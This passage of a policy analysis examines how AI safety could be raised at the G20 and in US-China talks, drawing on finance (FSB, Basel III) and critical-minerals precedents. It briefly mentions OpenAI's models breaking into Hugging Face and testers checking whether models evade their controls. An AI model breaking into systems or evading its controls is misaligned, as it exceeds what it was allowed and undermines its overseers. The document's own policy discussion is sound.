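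The review, led by former FSB chair Randal Quarles, criticised a "concerning trend" of delayed or stalled reforms. Basel III will have taken nearly 20 years from its beginnings to full implementation. As of September 2025, the United Kingdom and the United States, home to two of the largest financial centres, had still not implemented the last measures, which dated from 2017. The UK planned to do so in January 2027. US regulators had proposed rules in 2023 but met strong opposition and had not announced a new timetable.

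They have since moved towards lower requirements. *Bank Deregulation Primer* (2026), by the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, estimates that changes to American rules will free capital worth 1.6 percentage points of the ratio. Regulators granted one point of that in October 2025, and the rest depends on newer proposals, including a revised version of the Basel rules. The FSB can record such a change but cannot stop it.

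Quarles's review also found that governments did best at carrying out the reforms they agreed soon after the crisis, and suggested this may be because the crisis was still fresh in their memory. Finance has stayed on summit agendas even as that memory has faded, because it has its own ministers, permanent staff and a yearly report. Those arrangements keep a subject on the agenda but cannot make governments act on it.

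### Rare earths and the Busan truce

Minerals reached the presidents through a trade conflict. Rare earths are a group of metals used in powerful magnets, which go into electric motors, wind turbines and guided weapons. China accounts for more than 90 percent of the supply, according to Asianet Newsable. During the tariff war of 2025, it paused some exports, then on 9 October announced much wider controls that would apply worldwide.

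A carmaker that runs out of magnets cannot finish its motors, and a new refinery takes years to build, so Chinese officials could threaten American production by withholding export licences. They did not have to persuade Washington that minerals mattered in principle, whereas campaigners for AI safety have to make that case for their subject.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to a truce. According to the White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the October controls and issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users and their suppliers. It would also let trade resume from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a maker of basic chips.

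In return, the United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and kept a further increase on hold until 10 November 2026. It also suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its export controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. Both governments had eased restrictions they had only recently introduced, and either could reinstate them.

The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that China's commerce ministry issued only a high-level statement, while the White House published the detailed terms. The two sides still had much to negotiate. But several of the truce's terms had an expiry date, so the two presidents would have to return to the bargain within a year or risk a new round of tariffs and controls. Few declarations on AI have set a similar deadline for revisiting safety.

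The United States and China returned to minerals in Beijing in May 2026, but the result was vaguer. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), China "will address U.S. concerns" about shortages of rare earths and other critical minerals, including yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. It will also address concerns about its restrictions on selling the equipment and technology used to process rare earths. Financial News' *U.S.-China Fact Sheet* (2026) observed that this was not a specific agreement on minerals.

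A promise to issue general licences is easier to check than a promise to address concerns, because an importer can find out whether China has issued a licence, while a government can say it has addressed a concern after one meeting. Yttrium, scandium and neodymium are all usually classed as rare earths, so the licences promised in Busan should have covered them. The Americans still named them six months later, which suggests that shortages had continued. China's restrictions on processing equipment also made it harder for other countries to build the refineries that would weaken its hold on supply.

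In Beijing, the presidents also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The Board of Trade deals with "non-sensitive goods", a category that may well exclude rare earths. If so, the most dangerous part of the trade relationship still depends on the two presidents and their immediate negotiators.

### Minerals at the G20

The G20 had taken up minerals before the crisis of 2025. According to the G20 Research Group's *2024 G20 Rio de Janeiro Summit Final Compliance Report* (2025), leaders at Rio de Janeiro in 2024 declared support for "reliable, diversified, sustainable and responsible" supply chains for the energy transition, including those for critical minerals. The dispute between the US and China made the subject more urgent. A draft prepared for the Johannesburg summit, quoted by Asianet Newsable, referred to protecting mineral supplies from geopolitical tensions and from trade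 measures that break World Trade Organization rules.

South Africa's presidency widened the appeal of critical minerals by including what producer countries wanted. *Critical minerals*, by the London research institute IIED, notes that the Johannesburg declaration supported processing minerals close to the mine, so that poorer countries could earn more than the price of raw ore. India proposed a recycling initiative at the summit, according to MP-IDSA's *G20 Johannesburg Endorses Critical Minerals Framework*. The Tribune reports that the leaders also welcomed a G20 Critical Minerals Framework, which their declaration described as a "voluntary, non-binding blueprint". The framework could appeal to both importers seeking secure supplies and exporters seeking income.

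The United States boycotted that summit but kept minerals on the programme when its own presidency began. At the energy ministers' meeting in Houston in September 2026, all the members reached consensus on supply chain security, clean cooking, infrastructure and water, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances U.S. Energy Priorities at G20 Energy Abundance Ministerial* (2026). Indus Age's *India joins G20 energy consensus* describes the minerals outcome as voluntary cooperation to make supply "resilient, affordable, secure and diversified", through means such as information sharing, investment, and processing in the producing countries. Much of this resembles the framework from the summit the United States had boycotted ten months earlier.

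China attended and joined the consensus, even though the American interior secretary, Doug Burgum, said the steps would help "reduce overreliance on any single supplier". Joining posed little immediate risk to China, because a commitment to diversify supply does not oblige it to export anything, and a new mine or refinery elsewhere will take years to affect its position.

Governments that wanted stronger language had to look elsewhere. Sxcoal's *G20 warns against export curbs* (2026) reports that the finance meeting in Asheville two weeks earlier had urged countries to avoid unnecessary export restrictions, but that meeting ended in a chair's statement. After the trade ministers failed to agree in Milwaukee, fifteen of them, not including China's, issued a separate text. That text, USTR's *Joint Ministerial Statement on Addressing Structural Excess Capacity and Production* (2026), warns that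 dependence on one country's products exposes its partners to "economic coercion, including arbitrary export restrictions".

Smaller groups have also gone further in practice. In June 2026 the G7 leaders set a target to rely on any single supplier outside the G7 and its partners for less than 60 percent of their rare earths and permanent magnets by 2030 (G7, 2026). In February, ministers of the International Energy Agency (IEA), an organisation of mostly rich energy-importing countries, declared that others were using access to minerals as a means of "leverage and control" (IEA, 2026). They expanded a programme that helps members prepare for supply emergencies and find new sources (IEA, 2026). The United States held its own minerals conference for 54 countries and the European Commission, as Zee Business' *US launches global push to reduce supply chain risks* reports.

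Minerals have a settled place at the G20 partly because governments ask little of each other there. The US and Chinese presidents handle the immediate threat to supply, allies plan how to reduce their exposure to it, and the G20 endorses diverse sources. A sponsor of AI safety should expect a similar division, in which a forum that includes both the United States and China agrees only to the mildest proposals.

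### How AI safety compares

| | Finance | Critical minerals | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses already suffered | Two international crises, with costly public rescues | Paused exports and shortages | Serious incidents, but no economy-wide loss |
| Ministry in charge | Finance ministries, with central banks | Energy, trade or mining ministries | Differs between countries and meetings |
| Agreed measurements | Capital and liquidity ratios | Quantities, prices and share from one supplier | None shared by all large powers |
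| Standing body | FSB, including the United States and China | IEA programme, without China as a full member | UN scientific panel, which advises but does not review governments |
| Bargaining leverage | Limited, since a crisis can hurt everyone | Strong, and mostly Chinese | Weak, since nobody can withhold safety itself |

The hardest gap for sponsors of AI safety to fill is the lack of a great loss, which no responsible person would want. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models alarmed specialists, but no finance minister had to find billions to repair the damage. Sponsors must therefore argue from incidents, tests and forecasts, which a sceptical government can dismiss more easily than a bank rescue. If they wait for a disaster, they may get rules that address only that kind of disaster.

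The choice of ministry is easier to influence. A finance minister can usually put a G20 recommendation to the country's bank regulators. A digital minister who agrees to a rule on frontier models may have no authority over the intelligence services that use them or the trade officials who control chips. In 2026 the American treasury secretary led talks on AI with China, while the G20's innovation ministers met separately in Chapel Hill. Finance ministries already have a reason to take part, since Bailey wrote to them in August about the threat frontier models pose to banks' computer systems. However, the FSB can act only within its own mandate.

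A peer review of AI safety could turn into an exchange of speeches unless governments agree on how to measure it. Regulators could compare banks because banks already kept accounts in money, but they still needed years to agree on what counted as capital. AI developers run many tests on their models, but governments have not agreed which tests matter or what result should lead to action. Governments could begin with facts that are easier to count, such as the number of hours between an incident and the first report of it.

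The minerals route looks even less promising for AI. If Washington threatened to stop warning Beijing about dangerous AI incidents unless China accepted a safety rule, China could stop its own warnings in reply, and both countries would be less safe. American controls on advanced chips do provide leverage, but Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI and would give up a lot by trading them for a promise about safety. Leverage also tends to produce temporary exchanges that either side can reverse, such as the Busan truce.

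AI safety therefore resembles finance in that a failure in one country can harm many others. Its politics are closer to those of critical minerals, because the two governments whose consent matters most are also competing over the technology. Most proposals for an international AI body borrow from finance and also have to deal with that competition.

### Proposals for an AI stability board

Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, has proposed a Geotechnology Stability Board and likened it to the Financial Stability Board. The new board would coordinate a response, while a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change would assess the evidence. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI, but governments have not created the board.

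*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) gives a more detailed plan based on the bank rules. It compares frontier AI with banking before 2008 and identifies two gaps. People may discover a risk without acting on it, and someone who reviews models one at a time may miss a danger building up across the industry. For example, several developers might rely on the same faulty safeguard, just as many banks once held the same bad mortgage debt.

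Mehta proposes making safeguards rise automatically with capability. Under Basel III, a bank that takes on more risky assets must hold more capital. His three AI counterparts to the capital buffer would track computing power at risk, the hours experts have spent attacking a model to find its faults, and how robust its alignment is (how reliably it keeps to its intended aims). If capability grew quickly and the buffers did not, the developer would have to strengthen its controls. The plan also covers models that companies use internally, which outsiders otherwise seldom see.

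The scheme's weak point is measurement, because regulators can express a bank's capital and its losses in the same currency, but an hour of testing has no fixed value in accidents prevented. A developer could accumulate many hours of easy tests, as banks once found assets that looked safer on paper than they were. Mehta lists seven ways the scheme could fail and proposes exercises to test it. Running such exercises would be a sensible first step before any government attached penalties to the scores.

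Other proposals take different financial bodies as their model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry down if necessary. FINRA oversees American securities brokers, who must belong to it, and can fine or expel them. The FSB lacks such powers, but FINRA's depend on American law and would not reach a developer in Hangzhou.

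*International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a 2023 paper, looks to bodies such as the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. The paper raises the possibility that countries with inadequate AI rules might one day lose access to powerful systems. That risk would give countries that import AI some reason to follow a standard, but it would have little effect on China or the United States, which build their own.

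OpenAI has supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. China's membership would give the body enough reach, but Beijing would find American leadership hard to accept, especially now that it has founded its own AI organisation. The FSB avoids some of this difficulty because its chair comes from among its members and its recommendations need consensus.

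The main argument for copying the FSB is that it required little of governments at the start. G20 leaders founded it five months after their first summit, without waiting for parliaments to ratify a treaty. The United States and China both belong to it. Their officials also work together on the details of bank regulation. For example, the group that compiles the Basel capital figures includes staff from China's banking regulator and the Federal Reserve.

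The Basel Committee also has a way to protect confidential data. Banks submit the data to their national supervisors, and the committee publishes combined results. An AI board could work the same way, with each government collecting reports from its own developers and passing on agreed totals or warnings. Neither country would have to open its laboratories to the other. They would need some trust in each other's figures, but less than if the scheme began with foreign inspectors.

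Critics can reply that banks and AI developers have opposite incentives. Each bank has some interest in the soundness of its rivals, because when one large bank fails, the others may lose money they lent it, and frightened customers may withdraw deposits from them too. A leading AI developer, by contrast, may gain customers when a rival has a setback, and it fears that any pause for safety will let a competitor overtake it.

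Before 2008 banks competed by lending more against less capital, and a cautious bank could lose business to a bolder one. Governments competed too, because lenient rules can attract financial firms. At Pittsburgh the G20 leaders promised to "raise standards together" so that their banks would compete on equal terms. A common rule helped the cautious bank because its rivals had to follow it too. A common rule could also help an AI developer that wants more time for testing.

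The reply is stronger for companies than for governments. After 2008 the large governments all wanted sturdier banks, since they would have to pay for the next rescue. The US and China each hope to gain power from AI, and each may accept some danger to stay ahead. Even in finance the shared interest weakened over time, as the American moves to lower capital requirements suggest. An AI board would probably work best on problems where caution would barely set either country back in the race, such as sharing warnings about incidents or keeping dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. It would have much less influence over how fast either country develops its models.

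An AI rule that took as long as Basel III would arrive many generations of models too late. But the FSB had a list of the most important banks within about two years, before all of Basel III was in place. An AI board could start with a yearly list of the developers whose failures would do the most harm across borders, and ask each home government to name an official responsible for them, while experts continued to argue about how to measure safety.

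## Raising AI safety at the G20

The United States, which hosted the G20 in 2026, put AI on the programme but mostly wanted countries to adopt it faster. A government that wanted the G20 to discuss AI safety had to persuade the United States first. Innovation ministers met in Chapel Hill at the start of September and agreed on ways to speed up AI adoption, but they left out safety almost entirely. Finance ministers, who met in Asheville the same week, had more reason to worry because AI had started to find flaws in the software that banks depend on.

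### The American presidency

The United States promised to return the G20's focus to economic growth and built its programme around four working groups, down from 15 in the sherpa track. The Lowy Institute sees nothing inherently wrong with a leaner G20, since a forum that takes on every global problem can give little attention to each. Technology kept a working group, so ministers gave AI more time than they might have with a fuller agenda. But a sponsor whose idea failed in that group had few others to try.

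The sherpas met in Washington on 29 and 30 June to work on the leaders' declaration. Two delegation members told Patrick that the Americans wanted to remove language on poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender, and to limit the text to immigration, transnational crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". Technology is not on that list, although a sentence on terrorists using AI would fit under terrorism. The list may be incomplete, since both delegates spoke anonymously and one clearly resented the American approach.

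Trump had announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa. He accused its government of mistreating white Afrikaners and objected to how it had handed over the G20 presidency. President Cyril Ramaphosa replied that his country was a founding member and intended to keep taking part. The exclusion removed the member with the most reason to defend the previous year's work. It may also have made smaller governments more careful about annoying the host over a subject not vital to them.

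### What ministers agreed in Chapel Hill

The Commerce Department and the White House science office hosted the G20 innovation ministers, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026) reports that on the first day the Americans pressed the other members not to create new rules for AI. On the second day, the ministers reached consensus on a joint statement and the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies.

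Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The figure fits a meeting without South Africa, since the G20 has 21 members. The ministers called themselves those "who assembled in Chapel Hill", which avoided mentioning South Africa's absence.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that the G20's Innovation Working Group had completed the principles over several months and that a country could adopt them without harmonising its laws or regulators with those of other countries (Gökkoyun, 2026, *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*).

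The G20's *Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026) contains 24 principles in three parts, which follow a technology from research through commercial trials to wide adoption. The term "artificial intelligence" never appears, because the ministers were writing about emerging technologies in general. The words "safety" and "incident" are also absent.

On adoption, the ministers want governments to rely on existing law where they can and add new regulation only for "novel considerations" it cannot handle. They also ask regulators to consider "the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption", but not the downsides of adopting AI too early. They do, however, mention balancing risks against opportunities when setting standards.

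The ministers mention testing repeatedly, but mostly as a step towards bringing products to market. They favour regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials where a regulator relaxes some of the usual rules, and they want real-world tests of whether a product is feasible and performs well. Safety testers of frontier models instead try to find out what a criminal could do with a model, or whether it will evade its controls, and the result may be a reason not to release it. A model could do very well in the trials the ministers describe and still be able to help a criminal break into a bank.

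The principles cover skills and intellectual property only briefly. Ministers support training and digital literacy, and they want researchers to respect intellectual property when sharing results from abandoned projects. The accompanying ministerial statement from the G20 (2026) has a full chapter on each subject. On skills, the ministers want apprenticeships, retraining, and AI lessons for teachers and pupils. A separate list of nine AI Prosperity Objectives from the G20 (2026) adds detail, and companies and universities can voluntarily support it through an "AI Prosperity Compact". On intellectual property, the ministers defend copyright and trade secrets and want remedies against misappropriation. They leave each country to decide through its own legal system how copyright applies to AI.

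The word "safety" appears once in the ministerial statement, in a passage on using AI to compare countries' technical standards. It refers to a kind of data that AI could help officials compare, not to the safety of AI itself. The ministers also affirm that consumers will decide through competition which AI models best meet their needs. This gives little protection to people who never chose the model, such as the customers of a bank attacked with its help.

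A sponsor of AI safety could still cite some of the ministers' language. The ministers acknowledged the G20 AI Principles of 2019, which include "robustness, security and safety". They also encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to what the government institutes that test frontier models already do. A sponsor could also argue that a model able to find and exploit software flaws by itself is the sort of "novel consideration" that justifies a new rule. The Americans could reply that the same ministers called on members to make their own policies and preserve national sovereignty over emerging technologies.

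### How AI became a worry for banks

In the spring of 2026, Mythos, a new model from the American developer Anthropic, exposed serious flaws in widely used software. Banks and other companies had to make urgent repairs, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use such a model to disrupt markets.

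Breaking into a bank's network used to take scarce expertise, because an attacker had to find a flaw, write a program to exploit it, and then work through several more steps to reach anything valuable. *When machines attack* (Yong, 2026), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, explains that frontier models can identify critical flaws, develop working exploits and carry out increasingly complex attacks on their own. This reduces the skill, time and money an attacker needs. Defenders can use the same abilities to find flaws first and respond faster. But a bank has to repair every affected system without interrupting payments, and missing one may be enough to let an attacker in.

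A cyberattack on one bank becomes a problem for finance ministers when it spreads. Many banks depend on the same few technology suppliers, so a single flaw could stop several banks at once and frighten the customers of the rest. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Andrew Bailey, the FSB's chair, told banks and their suppliers to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms".

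The US Treasury responded at home first. By mid-May it was working with the eleven largest American banks to make sure they repaired their systems, and it planned to do the same with regional and community banks, Lawder reports. It was also consulting Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The administration opposed new AI rules, but it was already treating a frontier model as a possible threat to the financial system. That gives a G20 sponsor a better opening to raise AI safety than any passage in the Carolina Principles does.

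The FSB was meanwhile preparing advice for banks on their own use of AI. Its members discussed a draft in London on 1 June, and it opened a public consultation on 10 June. Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption* places the consultation amid growing concern about cyber security, prompted partly by Mythos. The draft listed twelve practices for directors and senior managers, four on governance and eight on managing an AI system throughout its life. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) states that they are not meant to become an international standard. The practices could help a bank avoid accidents with its own AI, but they are addressed to the bank, not the company that trained the model.

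Bailey went further in his letter to the G20 finance ministers on 31 August. His two previous letters had focused on topics such as the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. This time he called the effect of AI on cyber risk the most immediate concern and said many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, as Seers reported for Reuters. "The risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders," he wrote, as quoted in Roland (2026), *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*.

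Bailey also asked governments to take steps, as a priority, to support "safe and responsible model release and deployment". His request, which went to the finance ministers of both the United States and China, extends well beyond banking. It concerns a central question of AI safety: what should happen before a developer lets the public use a model. The Financial Stability Board said it was considering what it could do itself.

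Finance officials also worry that investors have paid too much for AI. In November the FSB's members warned that debt used to fund AI investment was rising fast and that borrowers might default if revenues disappointed (日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念* (2026)). Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026) reports similar concern at the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve. A crash in AI shares could do great damage, but it could happen even if every model were safe. Finance ministers could spend a whole session on "AI risk" and discuss only share prices, so sponsors of AI safety should watch for confusion between the two risks.

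### What the finance ministers accepted in Asheville

Bailey's letter came out on the day the finance ministers' meeting began. In the chair's statement that followed, the ministers and central bank governors of the G20 (2026) mentioned AI in five of 17 paragraphs:

| Paragraph | What it contains on AI |
|---|---|
| 5 | Welcomes AI investment, recognises the need to address financial and other sector-specific risks, and supports using AI to strengthen cyber resilience |
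| 6 | Central banks will try to separate AI's effect on productive capacity from changes in demand |
| 7 | Economies that embrace responsible AI will probably set the pace of growth |
| 15 | Looks forward to the FSB's finished practices for banks |
| 17 | Welcomes work against fraud, including fraudsters' use of AI |

The finance ministers' statement does not include Bailey's request about the release of models. Kirton (2026), in *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville*, counts 41 commitments in the statement, one about AI itself and another related to it. He concludes that the finance ministers largely left AI to their colleagues in Chapel Hill. But those colleagues were working on adoption, and neither meeting dealt with the danger Bailey had described.

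China objected to paragraphs 4, 10, 11 and 13. Paragraph 4 covers supply chains, including critical minerals, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Paragraphs 10 and 11 cover trade imbalances and the "non-market policies" that other members blame for them. Paragraph 13 covers the debts of poorer countries, many of which owe money to China. Kirton suggests that the Chinese delegates may have been leaving any concessions to Xi, and that the Americans may have insisted too firmly on their own wording.

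China had little reason to object to the five paragraphs on AI, and did not, since they place almost no demands on any government. Still, it accepted a reference to the risks of AI in a text that Americans drafted, while disagreeing with them about nearly everything else. That dispute lowered the status of the AI paragraphs, because even wording that no member opposed was issued only in the chair's name.

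Some critics wanted the ministers to discuss other harms. In *Finance*, written for the advocacy group Third World Network, Kanth (2026) complained that the ministers ignored job losses and the effects of data centres. Developing countries may well care more about those problems than about the release of frontier models, and a sponsor who needs their support may have to include those problems too.

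### Five routes for a sponsor

The Innovation Working Group was the obvious place to start in 2026. Its officials knew the subject, had months to negotiate and could send an agreed text to ministers. But the United States, as host, ran the group and had set it up to promote AI adoption. A sponsor might have got furthest with a small addition to something the Americans already wanted. In Chapel Hill, for example, the ministers promised to develop ways to measure the results of AI trials in public services. They could have agreed to count failures as well as benefits, so that a hospital would record wrong answers along with hours saved. That would help prevent accidents but do little about misuse or loss of control.

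Finance ministers, who run the G20's finance track, have authority over banks, understand how one failure can spread, and can call on the FSB's permanent staff. Bessent, who chaired the Asheville meeting, already knows the subject from his talks with China. But this track would take a narrower view of AI safety. An attack on bank software fits easily within the ministers' remit, but a model that helps someone make a pathogen, or one that its developers can no longer control, does not. Most finance ministers also cannot order an AI company to delay a release. A sponsor who takes this route is likely to see progress on cyber risk first, and perhaps on nothing else.

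Any member can hold a side event on AI safety around the summit and invite scientists, developers and other governments, without needing consensus. The Americans brought business executives into both September meetings. They also held a "fireside chat" on financial literacy in the spring, which the Asheville statement welcomed a few months later. But they were the host, and another country's panel on AI safety could not count on the same mention in the official text. The host also influences who can attend and report. Kirton notes that the Americans refused accreditation in Asheville to reporters from several major news organisations.

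Like-minded members could instead publish their own text, as fifteen trade ministers did after their meeting in Milwaukee. The five G20 countries that signed September's call for control of frontier models could do this in Miami with little preparation. They would get some attention but would still be asking for restraint from two governments that had not signed.

**A report from an international body.** Governments find it hard to refuse a request for a report, because agreeing commits them only to receiving it. The report gives officials a reason to discuss the subject at a later meeting. The American presidency has used this method often. *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins* (Basar, 2026) reports that in October the FSB delivered papers on AI, regulatory modernisation and other subjects at the presidency's request. In Asheville the ministers had also asked the OECD for an interim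 report on taxes and business by the end of the year.

The G20 could usefully ask the FSB how a single software flaw could spread through the financial system, and what each member government does before a developer releases a model that can find such flaws. The second question might stretch the FSB's mandate, but Bailey has already raised the matter. Other bodies have more obvious drawbacks. The OECD knows a great deal about AI policy but does not include China, and the United States opposed the appointment of the UN scientific panel. Whichever body writes the report, ministers may "welcome" it and do nothing more.

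**Waiting for the next presidency.** The United Kingdom holds the G20 presidency in 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, contributed an article, "Artificial intelligence, climate and the 2027 G20 agenda", to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026), a volume published ahead of the summit. The title puts AI first, but that alone does not commit Britain to anything on safety. Britain's record is more encouraging, since it held the Bletchley summit, runs one of the leading institutes for testing frontier models and joined the Paris Call in November.

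AI safety may also become easier to raise in the finance track. The heads of the American treasury and central bank hosted the Asheville meeting together, so Bailey, as governor of the Bank of England, would probably co-host in 2027. He would then help set the agenda for ministers who also receive his letters as chair of the FSB. In an October announcement carried by Basar, the FSB said the safe adoption of AI would remain an important part of its work in 2027.

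Waiting has a drawback, since frontier models can change a lot in a year. Britain will also need American and Chinese consent for anything it wants in a leaders' declaration, and a proposal that looks like a revival of Bletchley could provoke the Trump administration. Britain did not sign the September call, so it may itself be wary of going too far.

A sponsor acting in December 2026 would probably do best to request an FSB report now, for delivery during the British presidency. The Americans could accept this without agreeing to any new rule, and it would extend work their treasury has already begun. The request would also remain in place when the host changes, while a working group might not.

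### Whether the G20 is the right forum

The best reason to use the G20 is its membership. The United States and China both belong to it, as do India, Brazil, Indonesia and other large developing countries. Banks and hospitals in these developing countries are exposed to the same attacks, yet most of the countries do not build frontier models and take no part in meetings between the American and Chinese presidents. The smaller groups that have asked for more on AI safety do not include both the United States and China.

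Critics can reply that the G20 has too many members to agree on anything demanding. Its record in 2026 gives them plenty of evidence, and the Lowy Institute points out that shortening the agenda did not remove the underlying conflicts. The divisions went well beyond economics. The Russian finance minister came to Asheville for his first such meeting since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and European officials refused to be photographed with him. The United States was at war with Iran and had shut out a founding member.

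But none of those disputes was about AI, and the members agreed on AI in both September meetings despite their differences over trade, debt and shipping. The more immediate obstacle was that the host did not ask for anything on safety. This offers a sponsor only limited reassurance, because the agreement of 2026 might quickly disappear if a British draft called for testing before release.

The complaint that the G20 is too focused on economics is harder to answer. Kirton argues that its members treat it as a "global security governor", and the finance ministers do discuss terrorism and the financing of weapons, but they approach both by following payments and supervising banks. A similar approach to AI can deal with fraud, attacks on banks and dependence on a few suppliers, but it is a poor way to decide how much autonomy a model should have or when its developer should stop training it.

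The G20 is therefore better suited to spreading a safety practice than to inventing one. If the United States and China had already agreed on how to report a serious AI attack on a bank, the G20 could bring in the other large economies and ask the FSB to follow their progress. The G20 is much less likely to produce the first limit on frontier models.

### Expectations for Miami

By early December, technology had a prominent place in the leaders' programme. The Global Governance Media volume lists three themes for the summit, and the one on innovation includes "supporting super intelligence and digital innovation that benefits everyone". "Super intelligence" here simply means AI. "We need just, equitable artificial intelligence governance", Xi's contribution to the same volume, suggests by its title that he wanted to raise AI in Miami, with at least as much emphasis on fairness between countries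 as on safety.

In Kirton's reading of their agenda, the Americans wanted a summit that ended in consensus. That gives every other member a little bargaining power in the last days, including over AI, but it also gives the host a reason to drop any contentious sentence. *Finale in Miami* (Brozus 2026), published by the German research institute SWP on 4 December, calls the American presidency "disruptive". Another chair's statement would not be surprising.

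The declaration would most likely endorse the Carolina Principles and repeat the ministers' promises on AI adoption and skills. Mentioning the FSB's work would be a modest gain for AI safety, and requesting a further report on frontier models would be a larger one. The easiest wording to add is probably the 2019 phrase "robustness, security and safety". A government that wants it included has until the sherpas' last meeting ends on 12 December.

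## Raising AI safety between the United States and China

In 2026 American and Chinese officials discussed AI safety in the same talks as tariffs, soybeans and rare earths. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led those talks. Trump and Xi met in May, September and November. The clearest results came in September, when both governments announced a dialogue on AI and an incident channel. After the November meeting Bessent also claimed the two countries had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but China's readout contains nothing about it.

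### Beijing in May

AI came up in Beijing partly because of Mythos, the Anthropic model that had exposed serious flaws in widely used software that spring. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute describes the Chinese reaction in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford University. Chinese officials first suspected American hype, or a pretext for restricting China's access. Later they worried that American companies would build powerful tools for cyberattacks, keep them from China and leave Chinese telecoms networks and infrastructure vulnerable. Lee thinks this gave Beijing a real incentive to support shared practices on misuse, cyberattacks that escalate and communication in a crisis.

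Bessent described a less equal arrangement in May, saying the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the AI rules and then "roll those out to the world", Lawder reports. Chinese officials would find it easier to defend a joint practice at home than an American one, even if the content were the same.

The presidents agreed to restart government talks on AI, which had lapsed after a single round in Geneva in 2024, but they signed nothing on the subject. Stan (2026) still criticized them for this four months later in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

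The visit probably did more for AI safety indirectly, by creating the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment. Neither board deals with AI safety, but both gave Bessent and He reasons to keep meeting. In the DigiChina forum, Junmin Wang, a sociologist at the University of Memphis, counts the boards among the summit's profound but less noticed achievements. She argues that regular negotiation could stop either government from wrecking the truce with a "surprise attack", even if it does not make them trust each other.

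### New York in September

Bessent and He met in New York on 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in Washington. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part. Xinhua's short account, which China Daily carried, is almost entirely about trade and ends with one sentence on AI. According to Roytburg, China's commerce ministry said on 24 September the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first since Trump returned to office, though not the first ever.

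In New York, the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for something similar that week, but wanted governments to reach it in stages. They would start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and finally set up a global alert system.

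Bessent started with warnings about incidents, and only between the United States and China. This was easier because a government can promise to report an incident without giving up weapons or admitting inspectors, but neither side can tell whether the other is reporting everything.

Expectations were low in the days before the summit. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) observed that each country saw the other as the problem.

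### What the presidents said at the White House

On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that super intelligence would be a big topic of discussion but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added, "That is China's position also", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The post ended "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, which prosecutes crimes after they occur.

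Hours later, standing next to Trump, Xi said the two countries had the capability and responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

Xi sounded much friendlier to AI safety than Trump did, but his statement committed him to very little. He did not say who should control an AI system or how anyone would know that control had failed. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he also asked the two countries to "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". Chinese officials object to American export controls in much the same terms. Roytburg notes that talking about human control also let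 Beijing present itself as the responsible party, since speakers at the Security Council had used nearly the same words the day before.

Trump's post can be reconciled with the agreement that followed. Governments can exchange views and report incidents without slowing down developers, so a president who opposes limits on AI can accept both. His claim about China is harder to reconcile, because Xi had asked for the two countries to prevent misuse together. A sponsor who needed Trump's consent in September would have done better to propose a line of communication than a guardrail, even if the two had much the same purpose.

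### Two texts for one agreement

The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese text, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), on Saturday. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American sentences on AI in full, so they can be compared with the Chinese ones.

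| | American text | Chinese text |
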